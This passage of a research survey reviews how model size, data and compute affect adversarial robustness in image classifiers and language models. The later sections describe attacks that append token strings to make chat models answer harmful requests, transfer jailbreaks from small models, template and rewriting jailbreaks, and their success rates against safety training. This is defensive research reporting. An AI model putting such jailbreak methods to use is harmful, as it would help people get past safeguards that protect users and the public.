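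The five most robust versions all had a short last stage. The best had half as many parameters as the standard design, which ranked 45th. Making the last stage narrower also improved robustness, but removing layers from the first two stages reduced it. Removing the last stage completely reduced robustness by 2 points.

Huang, Wang and colleagues then scaled their best design up and down:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
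|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% | 36.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% | 35.9% |
| 17 million | 87.0% | 55.0% | 36.8% |
| 38 million | 87.7% | 55.3% | 36.9% |
| 68 million | 88.1% | 55.4% | 37.2% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points as the network became 64 times as large. The attack success rate, again calculated from the reported figures, hardly changed. Larger networks classified more clean images correctly, but attacks caused them to misclassify about the same share of those images.

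They suggest that wide, deep layers make a network steeper, and that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. Their measurements support this, since narrowing the last stage made the whole network smoother, while narrowing the first did not. Their theorem is weaker evidence because it assumes independent random weights, and its limit grows with width only if the typical weight size stays the same. Common methods of setting starting weights make them smaller in wider layers, which cancels the effect.

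In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks and also found no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or width. For a given amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, up to a point. Increasing a standard design from 36.5 to 267 million parameters raised its accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.7% to 52.8%, while a redesigned network with 19 million parameters reached 54.4%. Enlarging the new design to 147 million parameters added another 1.9 points.

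Both studies kept the regularization strength fixed as the networks grew, which Wu, Chen and colleagues found holds back wide networks. Tuning it for each size might have shown a larger benefit. When training stops can matter as much as the architecture. In one network that Huang, Wang and colleagues trained, robust accuracy under PGD fell 3.2 points, from 53.1% at its best to 49.9% at the end of training, while their redesigned architecture typically gained 1 to 3 points.

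Differences between types of network can be larger still. In the same experiments, a DenseNet with 7 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for a wide ResNet with 66 million and 39.8% for a VGG network with 9 million. Because earlier studies seldom controlled for size, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares design choices at fixed parameter budgets. *NERO-Net* (2026) notes that when every network in a study is adversarially trained, it is hard to tell how much of the robustness comes from the architecture itself.

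Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025) reduced the influence of late layers without removing them. In *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, they randomly skipped layers while training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and skipped deeper layers more often. The network became more robust under AutoAttack and lost little clean accuracy.

More training data made a bigger difference than any of these changes in width or depth. The 66-million-parameter ResNet of Huang, Wang and colleagues reached 61.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with 500,000 extra images, compared with 51.8% for the best of three training methods without the extra images. With the added data, the advantage of their redesigned network over the standard one shrank from 1.6 points to 0.6.

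## Scaling laws for adversarial training on images, and their predicted ceiling

To find out how much a larger network gains when it has plenty of training images, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the network and its training data.

### A formula for size, data and image quality

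Their eight wide ResNets had 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 is too small for such a study, so they used image generators to make millions more images, in seven grades of quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst grade to 1.65 for the best. They trained the networks on 5 to 100 million images of four of the grades, and on 5 to 30 million of the other three. Training used almost every image only once, so longer training meant new images.

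The formula has a term for size, a term for data and a floor:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $L$ a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked test images. The best fit was $A = 6.69$, $a = 0.24$ and $b = 0.23$. The other two values depend on the FID, written here as $q$:

$$B = 9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28} \qquad\qquad E = 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

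Poorer images therefore raise the floor, which neither a larger network nor more images can lower. They also reduce $B$, the part of the loss that more images can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main values to 40 networks trained on the best images, and the effect of quality to networks trained on three other grades. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two further grades, but it fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst grade.

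Robust accuracy fell with the loss in almost a straight line:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which is usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

### What a tenfold larger network gains

The table applies the formula to the best generated images, for which the floor is 0.561.

| Parameters | Training images | Size term | Data term | Predicted robust accuracy |
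|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 10 million | 0.107 | 0.185 | 61.8% |
| 300 million | 10 million | 0.062 | 0.185 | 65.2% |
| 300 million | 100 million | 0.062 | 0.109 | 70.9% |
| unlimited | 10 million | 0 | 0.185 | 69.8% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0 | 83.7% |

Making the network ten times larger adds 3.4 points if the data stays the same, and another tenfold increase would add only about 2. Training the 300-million-parameter network on ten times as many images adds 5.7 points for the same increase in computation. With 10 million images, even an infinitely large network would not quite reach 70%.

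The formula closely matches an independent comparison. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers tested with AutoAttack, includes two wide ResNets that another team trained on 100 million generated images. One has about 36 million parameters and the other about 267 million. The formula predicts a difference of 2.9 points between them, and the actual difference is 2.7 (63.4% against 66.1%). The larger network also has a lower attack success rate, at 25.5% compared with 27.6%. In the study by Huang, Wang and colleagues, which used far less data, making the network 64 times as large left the attack success rate unchanged. Increasing a network's size may therefore make its correct answers harder to overturn only with enough training images.

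The benefit of size could be somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with the same regularization strength for every network, but Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wide networks do best with stronger regularization.

### A record and a predicted plateau

The scaling law also showed that earlier record attempts had used networks that were too large for their datasets. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It classified 71.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the previous record. Their most robust network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. It correctly classified 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% of attacked ones, so the attack succeeded on 21% of the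 images it had classified correctly. The scaling law predicts 73.6% accuracy under attack for a network and dataset of this size, although both are larger than any used to fit it.

With perfect generated images, the floor falls to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024 would need 3,000 years to perform. By their formula, the most efficient use of this computation is to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images. Training their record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

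The exact plateau is less certain than the formula's predictions for networks of ordinary size or the amount of compute needed for further progress, because it depends on the type of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law with no floor and a more complicated formula with one. For $10^{25}$ operations and good images, the three formulas predict losses of 0.50 (with no floor), 0.61 and 0.63. The same straight line converts these to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. That line comes from networks with robust accuracy well below 80%, so it may not hold at such low losses.

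### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what an image shows. To check this, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and did about 25% better on the original images. Assuming they would also have classified correctly the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%.

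The researchers counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test images, were invalid. In about 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object. The figure of about a tenth is the raters' average error, which also includes mistakes on valid images.

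These results make it possible to divide up the network's errors:

| Result on the 10,000 attacked images | Number |
|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, image no longer fits its label | 727 |
| Network wrong, image still fits, average person also wrong | about 330 |
| Network wrong, image still fits, average person right | about 1,570 |

The network falls 26 points short of a perfect score, and faulty test images account for about 7 of those points. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%, leaving a gap of 17 points. Part of that gap is unrelated to attacks, because the network misclassified about 630 of the images before anyone altered them.

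Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human score of 90.5% closely matches the scaling law's plateau. The match could be partly a coincidence. The three raters knew the dataset and the purpose of the study, and the attacker was trying to fool the network, not the raters. The share of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker is trying to fool. Earlier work cited in the paper found that attacked images mislead people more often when they were made to fool a robust network. As networks improve, attackers may therefore make more of the test images invalid, which would lower the ceiling.

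Invalid images can also appear in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker attack used in training had altered to look like a dog, or a mix of dog and horse. The network was still trained to label it a horse, which amounts to learning from a wrong label.

### More computation without new images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found much smaller gains from scale. They trained 320 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with about 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the number of attack steps, the length of training and the type of loss. For each level of computation $C$, they took the most robust network and fitted

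$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{0.01}$$

Ten times the computation then multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023. Starting from 60%, that is a gain of about 1.4 points.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained their networks on at most one million generated images in addition to the original training set. The longest runs went through the equivalent of 20 million images, so they repeated each image many times. By Bartoldson and colleagues' operation count, the record network took roughly 35 times as much computation as the most compute-intensive of these runs. The power law would predict about 62% robust accuracy for that network, but it reached 74%. The two studies are compatible, because much of the extra computation in the later one went into new images. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that robustness improved much faster with computation when they added generated images, and that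 network size then made more difference.

Small differences in training can affect robust accuracy more than a tenfold increase in computation. Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe as closely as they could and reached 59.9% robust accuracy, compared with the 63.6% reported in the original paper. They checked their code and settings but did not find the cause.

### A billion parameters on ImageNet

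ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10 because it has more classes and larger images, which make each attack step take more computation. Its usual perturbation budget is 4/255, half of CIFAR-10's. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by training vision transformers in two stages. The models trained first on shrunken images with attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. In one test, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

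The method needed less compute, so they could vary network size and data on ImageNet. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are standard designs of increasing size. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 73.0% | 52.5% | 28.1% |
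| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 74.8% | 54.7% | 26.9% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 76.5% | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| ViT-L | 13 million, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% | 24.5% |
| ViT-H | 13 million, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% | 23.4% |
| ViT-L | 400 million, longer training | 80.5% | 62.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion, longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% | 18.1% |

With the standard training set, the largest network was no harder to fool than the smallest, once its better clean accuracy was taken into account. With ten times as many images, ViT-H's lead over ViT-L grew from 0.2 to 2.2 points, and its attack success rate was lower too. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need larger datasets to benefit from their size, as the CIFAR-10 results also suggest. More varied images helped even without longer training, since ViT-L's robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points when it trained on the larger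 set but processed the same total number of images.

The most robust type of network also changed with scale. ConvNeXT, a modern convolutional design, was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B with the standard training set, but 3.7 points less robust than ViT-L with 400 million images. Comparing designs on a small dataset may therefore not show which is most robust on a large one.

The largest network, ViT-g, has 1.013 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous best, with about 12 times the training computation. It was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but it also resisted attacks with other kinds of limit better than earlier networks did. Against attacks limited by Euclidean length, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared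 with 56.2% for the best earlier network.

This network is ten to a hundred times smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimate of what a smooth fit to ImageNet requires. The result weakens their suggestion that ImageNet networks weren't robust simply because they were too small. The large improvement came from increasing data, computation and size together, while increasing size alone had done little. The result doesn't refute their law, because the law covers only networks that fit the noise in their labels. ViT-g has fewer parameters than training images, so it is very unlikely to have memorized the errors in all the captions.

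### The best results so far

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network first on CIFAR-10, with 73.7% robust accuracy, and listed no entries from 2025 or 2026. An ordinary wide ResNet on the same list has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has 44.0% robust accuracy. Since then, the attack success rate has fallen from about 49% to 21%.

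The second-place entry shows why such records should be interpreted carefully. It takes the record network and adds a step that removes small variations in its activations. This version scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would have been a new record, but an attack adapted to the added step reduced its score to 73.1%, below that of the original network.

A paper that is missing from the ranking reports a higher value. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 75.0% under AutoAttack with 95.8% clean accuracy. They used vision transformers and 50 million generated images, and separated the effect of size from that of longer training:

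| Network | Length of training (epochs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

ViT-L has roughly three times as many parameters as ViT-B. Switching to ViT-L gained 0.9 points, while training ViT-B three times as long gained 1.2 points for a similar increase in computation. The best result required both a larger network and longer training, and even with at least fifteen times the training computation, the model still misclassified a quarter of the attacked images.

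On ImageNet, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, half a percentage point above ViT-g. It attributes an important part of this result to generated images and network size, but also finds that the loss can start oscillating during training, after which the network overfits to the attacks it has seen.

### Too many images count as a cat

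The scaling laws describe how slowly robustness improves, but not why. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason. A network assigns far too many images to each class, including images that look like pure noise to people. If the set of images it classifies as "cat" extends almost everywhere in the space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to an image in that set.

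They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network is confident enough. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$, the effective dimension is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

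The effective dimension is 100 if variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class had an effective dimension of about 10. Training on a huge collection of captioned images did not help by itself. CLIP accepted images varying in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and the number was about the same when the caption was a string of random letters.

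A simple model shows why the dimension could matter. Suppose each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and a class fills an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of $D$ dimensions. The average squared difference between two random values is 1/6, so the dimensions in which the ellipsoid does not extend contribute about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

to the squared distance between a random image and the class. In simulations with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional class to about 50 for one that used every dimension. That is still a long way for an attacker, since changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The model explains the direction of the effect, but not how a barely visible change can be enough.

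Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, and found that robust accuracy was higher in networks whose classes had a lower effective dimension. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the classes had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions. The most robust networks averaged about 250, some 25 times as many as real photographs have. The random starting images were also further from the classes in more robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues report the same trends on ImageNet.

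Samples from the few classes with the lowest dimensions began to look like real objects. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses, from classes with 80, 133 and 140 dimensions. Samples from most other classes looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robust networks must at least match human concepts in dimension, but they do not claim that this is enough.

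The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measurement partly depends on robustness. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to random noise makes the network classify it as a cat with high confidence. The samples then remain almost as varied as the original noise, which gives a high dimension and a short distance. The confidence threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident, so a 90% threshold excludes most real photographs from the robust networks' classes. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

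The 18 networks also differ in size, training data and method, so the study does not show whether a larger network trained on the same data would wrongly accept fewer images.

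## Language models of the same family at different sizes

Larger image classifiers improved most under attack when they were also trained on more images. The Pythia language models were all trained on the same text, so comparing them better separates the effect of size from the effect of training data. Howe and colleagues attacked Pythia models ranging in size by a factor of about 1,500, and asked whether the attacker or the defender gains more from extra computation.

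### The models, tasks and attacks

The Pythia models in the study have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters when used as classifiers. The experimenters also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a stronger and more recent family, but its training is less transparent. The experimenters estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model read 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones about 10.5 trillion, so the models differ in amount of training data as well as size.

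Each model was trained on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers. The table gives the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia models reached on clean text.

| Task | Question | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
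| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Do these two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Even the smallest model does well on four of the tasks, which makes it possible to compare robustness across a wide range of sizes. A seventh test, run only on Qwen2.5, measured whether chat versions of the models still refused harmful requests under attack.

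All the attacks add a short string of tokens to the input, usually at the end. The random attack tries random strings until one works or it runs out of attempts. The gradient attack uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The query attack builds its string by testing candidates on the model, without gradients. The added string rarely changes the correct answer. For example, an insurance advertisement is still spam with ten unrelated words after it. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the instructions say to ignore any later text, so the answer cannot change. For the other tasks, the experimenters checked this by hand on a random sample.

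### Size without safety training

Larger Pythia models were often more robust before any training on attacks, but not on every task. On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference to robustness, although the largest model was clearly more accurate on clean text.

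Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were even less consistent. Size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the results on Helpful were unclear. In the refusal test, however, every larger model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' earlier safety training. The test is also harder to interpret at small sizes, since the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests before any attack.

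Chance explains some of the irregularity. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the Pythia results, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers built from slightly different versions of the same model, all saved during the last 3% of its original training, and found that their robustness varied widely. These differences, and those between random seeds, could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. The researchers suggest that training ends at one of many solutions that classify clean text equally well, only some of which resist attack. A comparison of two or three sizes can therefore easily show a trend, or no trend, by chance.

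The results on Spam and WordLength count against the simple version of the argument from redundancy, which holds that spare capacity is enough to protect a model. If it were, a 1,500-fold increase in parameters should help on every task. The results do not rule out a weaker effect that depends on the task.

### What the attacker gains from more computation

Each attack step on a larger model takes more computation, so Howe and colleagues express the attacker's effort as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model. Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so a given fraction corresponds to the same number of attack steps at every size.

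Measured this way, success rose smoothly with effort. If $p$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's computation, the results lie close to a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success, and the slope $a$ measures how quickly extra computation raises them. The slopes appear only in graphs, so the values here are illustrative. If $a = 1$, doubling the computation doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 2% to about 4%, and a rate of 50% to 67%. Going from 2% to 50% takes 49 times as much computation if $a = 1$, and about 2,400 times as much if $a = 0.5$.

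A shallower slope therefore helps the defender. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the experiments, describes attacks on larger models as starting from a lower success rate and having a shallower slope. In the full results, however, size hardly affected the slope under the gradient attack on PasswordMatch or WordLength, and the slope was steeper for larger models under the query attack on Spam. Attacks on the Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number of steps at every size, although each step takes more compute on a larger model.

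The smooth rise also means that a test with a fixed number of attack steps is a poor guide to how well a model would resist an attacker who uses more. A model that withstands ten steps may fail after a hundred, and the curves show no sign of a point beyond which more steps are useless.

### Fewer examples, more computation

Adversarial training made models of every size much more robust. In each round, the experimenters attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the clean data. They strengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained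 image classifiers tend to lose some accuracy on clean images.

The attacks and adversarial training used very little computation compared with pretraining. On Spam, an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining computation succeeded about half the time against Pythia models. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, an attack using the same amount of computation as before succeeded less than 10% of the time.

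Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall. Each round takes about ten times as much computation for a model ten times as large, so the larger model would have to reach the same robustness in a tenth of the rounds to match the smaller model's total, and the reduction was smaller than that. But Howe and colleagues point out that if people have to find the attacked examples by hand, the larger model's ability to learn from fewer of them is a major advantage.

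Larger models that started out more robust remained so during training, but the gap did not widen. As with image classifiers, then, size more reliably helped models learn from attacked examples than it made them robust without such training.

Robustness learned from one attack did not always carry over to another. Models of every size that trained against the gradient attack also became more robust to the weaker query attack. When the experimenters placed the gradient attack's string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

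Training against the random attack gave contradictory results. In the 2024 report, it protected larger models against the gradient attack but not smaller ones. In the later paper, small models benefited more, with the attack's success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%. The early test used only 10 attack steps, while the later experiments used up to 128, which may explain the reversal. A small model that fails almost every time can also gain from easy improvements that a larger one may already have.

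### The balance between attack and defense

Howe and colleagues plotted the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, to see whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more. The main plot covers the Spam task and has one line for each of nine Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Both axes are logarithmic and show computation as a fraction of the pretraining computation. The marks run from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ on the training axis and from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ on the attack axis, which shows computation per example.

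A straight line on such a plot corresponds to a power law. Let $C$ be the pretraining computation, $D$ the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the attack computation per example needed for a 2% success rate. Then

$$\frac{A}{C} = k\left(\frac{D}{C}\right)^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. If $s = 1$, doubling the adversarial training forces the attacker to double their effort as well. Every line in the plot has a slope below 1, so doubling the defense forces less than a doubling of the attack.

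The paper draws the slopes without printing their values. Suppose, for illustration, that $s = 0.5$:

| Increase in adversarial training | Increase in attack computation needed for 2% success |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times |

If both sides double their compute, the attacker now has about 1.4 times as much as it needs for a 2% success rate, so it succeeds more often. To force the attacker to double its compute, the defender must quadruple its own. The defender needs an even larger increase when the attack differs from the one used in training.

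At typical points on the plot, adversarial training takes about ten thousand times as much compute as attacking one example, a difference that is hard to see from the axes. But the defender only has to train the model once to protect it against everyone, while an attacker needs more compute for each new example. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who needs just one success has to try about 50 examples on average.

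### Why size might eventually favor the defender

For any single model, an attacker who increases computation as fast as the defender gains an advantage. But larger models have higher lines, meaning a larger $k$. When the same fraction of pretraining computation goes to adversarial training, attacking a larger model takes a larger fraction of its pretraining computation. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model with enough adversarial training would take more computation than defending it.

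Even when $k$ is the same, a larger model takes more computation to attack, although it is less efficient to train against a fixed number of attack steps. For example, if $s$ is again 0.5, and two Pythia models with the same $k$ differ tenfold in size but receive equal computation for adversarial training, the larger one withstands only about a third as many attack steps. Each step takes ten times as much computation, so attacking the larger model takes about 3.2 times as much in total.

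The extrapolation extends well beyond the models tested. On the main plot, the attack uses about a ten-thousandth as much compute as the defense. If every tenfold increase in model size quadrupled $k$, which is only a guess, closing that gap would take between six and seven tenfold increases, and the nine models in the plot span fewer than three. The lines also come from one type of attack, and a more efficient attack would lower them all. Better defenses could raise them, and Howe and colleagues mention ways of generating attacked examples with less compute that might change the slopes in the defender's favor.

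The argument also leaves out the computation needed to pretrain the larger model. Because both axes are fractions of $C$, a defender who moves to a model ten times as large appears to use no more computation, although pretraining it on the same text takes ten times as much. A more capable model may also be a more attractive target, as Howe and colleagues note, so attackers may be willing to use more computation to attack it.

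The extrapolation also assumes that the attacker has to work on the large model directly. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on the newer Qwen3-8B. The attacks succeeded on 15% of harmful requests. The success rate rose quickly at first and then leveled off, so this method was of limited use to the attacker. But the effort needed to prepare such an attack depends on the size of the small model, so enlarging the target does not increase it.

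### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation it takes to make chat models answer harmful requests. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 requests with a gradient attack, a rewriting attack and a template attack. In the rewriting attack, another language model keeps rewording the request. The template attack puts the request into ready-made wordings. The table gives the average operations per request (in trillions) by which half of the requests had succeeded, and the success rate after ten steps.

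| Attack | Measure | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Operations | 20 | 174 | 400 |
| Gradient | Success rate | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting | Operations | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Rewriting | Success rate | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Template | Operations | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Template | Success rate | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much effort on the largest model as on the smallest, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Since an attacker can choose whichever method takes the least effort, the largest model was nearly as easy to break as the smallest.

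The 20-fold increase in compute overstates how much harder the largest model is to fool. That model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the compute needed for a gradient step is almost proportional to the number of parameters. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model, while the number of steps rose by only about a third. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the largest model resists this attack. The template attack's compute is harder to break down this way because it includes running a judging model that stays the same size throughout.

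Training after pretraining mattered more than size for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. The attack succeeded on every request against the pretrained model and on 50% after the model had learned to imitate good answers. It succeeded on 67% after further training on people's preferences, and on 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Each of these three stages changed the success rate by more than a 15-fold difference in size did within Qwen2.5.

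Safety training can also reduce a model's vulnerability to one attack while increasing its vulnerability to another. The template attack succeeded slightly less often against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training than against the ordinary version (83% compared with 86%), but the gradient attack succeeded more often (67% compared with 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training covered requests in natural language, while gradient attacks produce strings unlike anything a person would write.

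### Reward models

Developers use reward models to train other language models, which may learn to write answers that score highly without being good, so robustness matters even without an attacker. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares three reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. All three learned from 26 million pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and had no adversarial training as far as the researchers know.

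In one group of attacks, the experimenters made small edits to the worse answer until it scored above the better one or they reached 512 edits. They changed letters, words or tokens, sometimes guided by gradients or by another language model's suggestions. The model with 3 billion parameters generally needed more edits or failed less often than the models with 1 billion and 8 billion. In another test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into the better answer and counted the attack as successful if the score rose at all. This attack succeeded more often against larger models.

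Three models are too few to establish that the middle size is best, given how much chance affected the Pythia results. The two smaller models also started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. The comparison does show that a more accurate scorer is not always more robust.

Adversarial training of a single reward model with 3 billion parameters had much clearer effects. Training on several kinds of attacked examples together cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%, and of simple letter and word edits from 93% to 63%. Training on edits alone gave little protection against inserted sentences. Success rates also depended heavily on the attacker's budget. In tests on models that search for relevant passages, a smaller budget made the benefit of adversarial training look much larger than it was.

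### A theorem that favors capacity

*Bigger Is Safer* gives the strongest theoretical case for larger language models. It studies a different kind of attack, which changes the task the model has to learn from the examples in its prompt. The model must estimate a linear rule with $d$ unknown coefficients from $N$ noisy examples and apply it to a new input. The attacker can replace the expected distribution of tasks with any other within a distance $\rho$, where distance is roughly how far the coefficients must move to turn one distribution into the other.

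The theorem limits the error under the worst such change:

$$\text{worst-case error} \;\leq\; \text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

apart from terms of order $1/N$. The number $m$ is the dimension of each attention head and stands for the model's capacity. $C_1$ does not depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$, and $C_2$ is 1/2. If the first added term matters most, quadrupling the capacity lets the model withstand an attack twice as large for the same extra error. The tolerated $\rho$ therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$.

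That growth cannot continue indefinitely under this bound, because the last term does not contain $m$. With 16 examples, that term is $\rho^2/8$. If the extra error may be at most 0.1, the bound gives no guarantee for attacks with $\rho$ above about 0.89, however large the model is, and only more examples can raise that limit.

The theorem also depends on strong simplifying assumptions. The model has one layer of linear attention, which omits the nonlinear step that ordinary attention uses to weigh words against each other, and it has no MLPs. The theorem also assumes that the tasks follow Gaussian distributions and that training finds the best possible weights. Under these assumptions, the model performs ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The ridge regression formula doesn't contain $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an added scaling assumption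 about how sensitive the model is to changes in the task. The researchers checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions largely presuppose the benefit of capacity.

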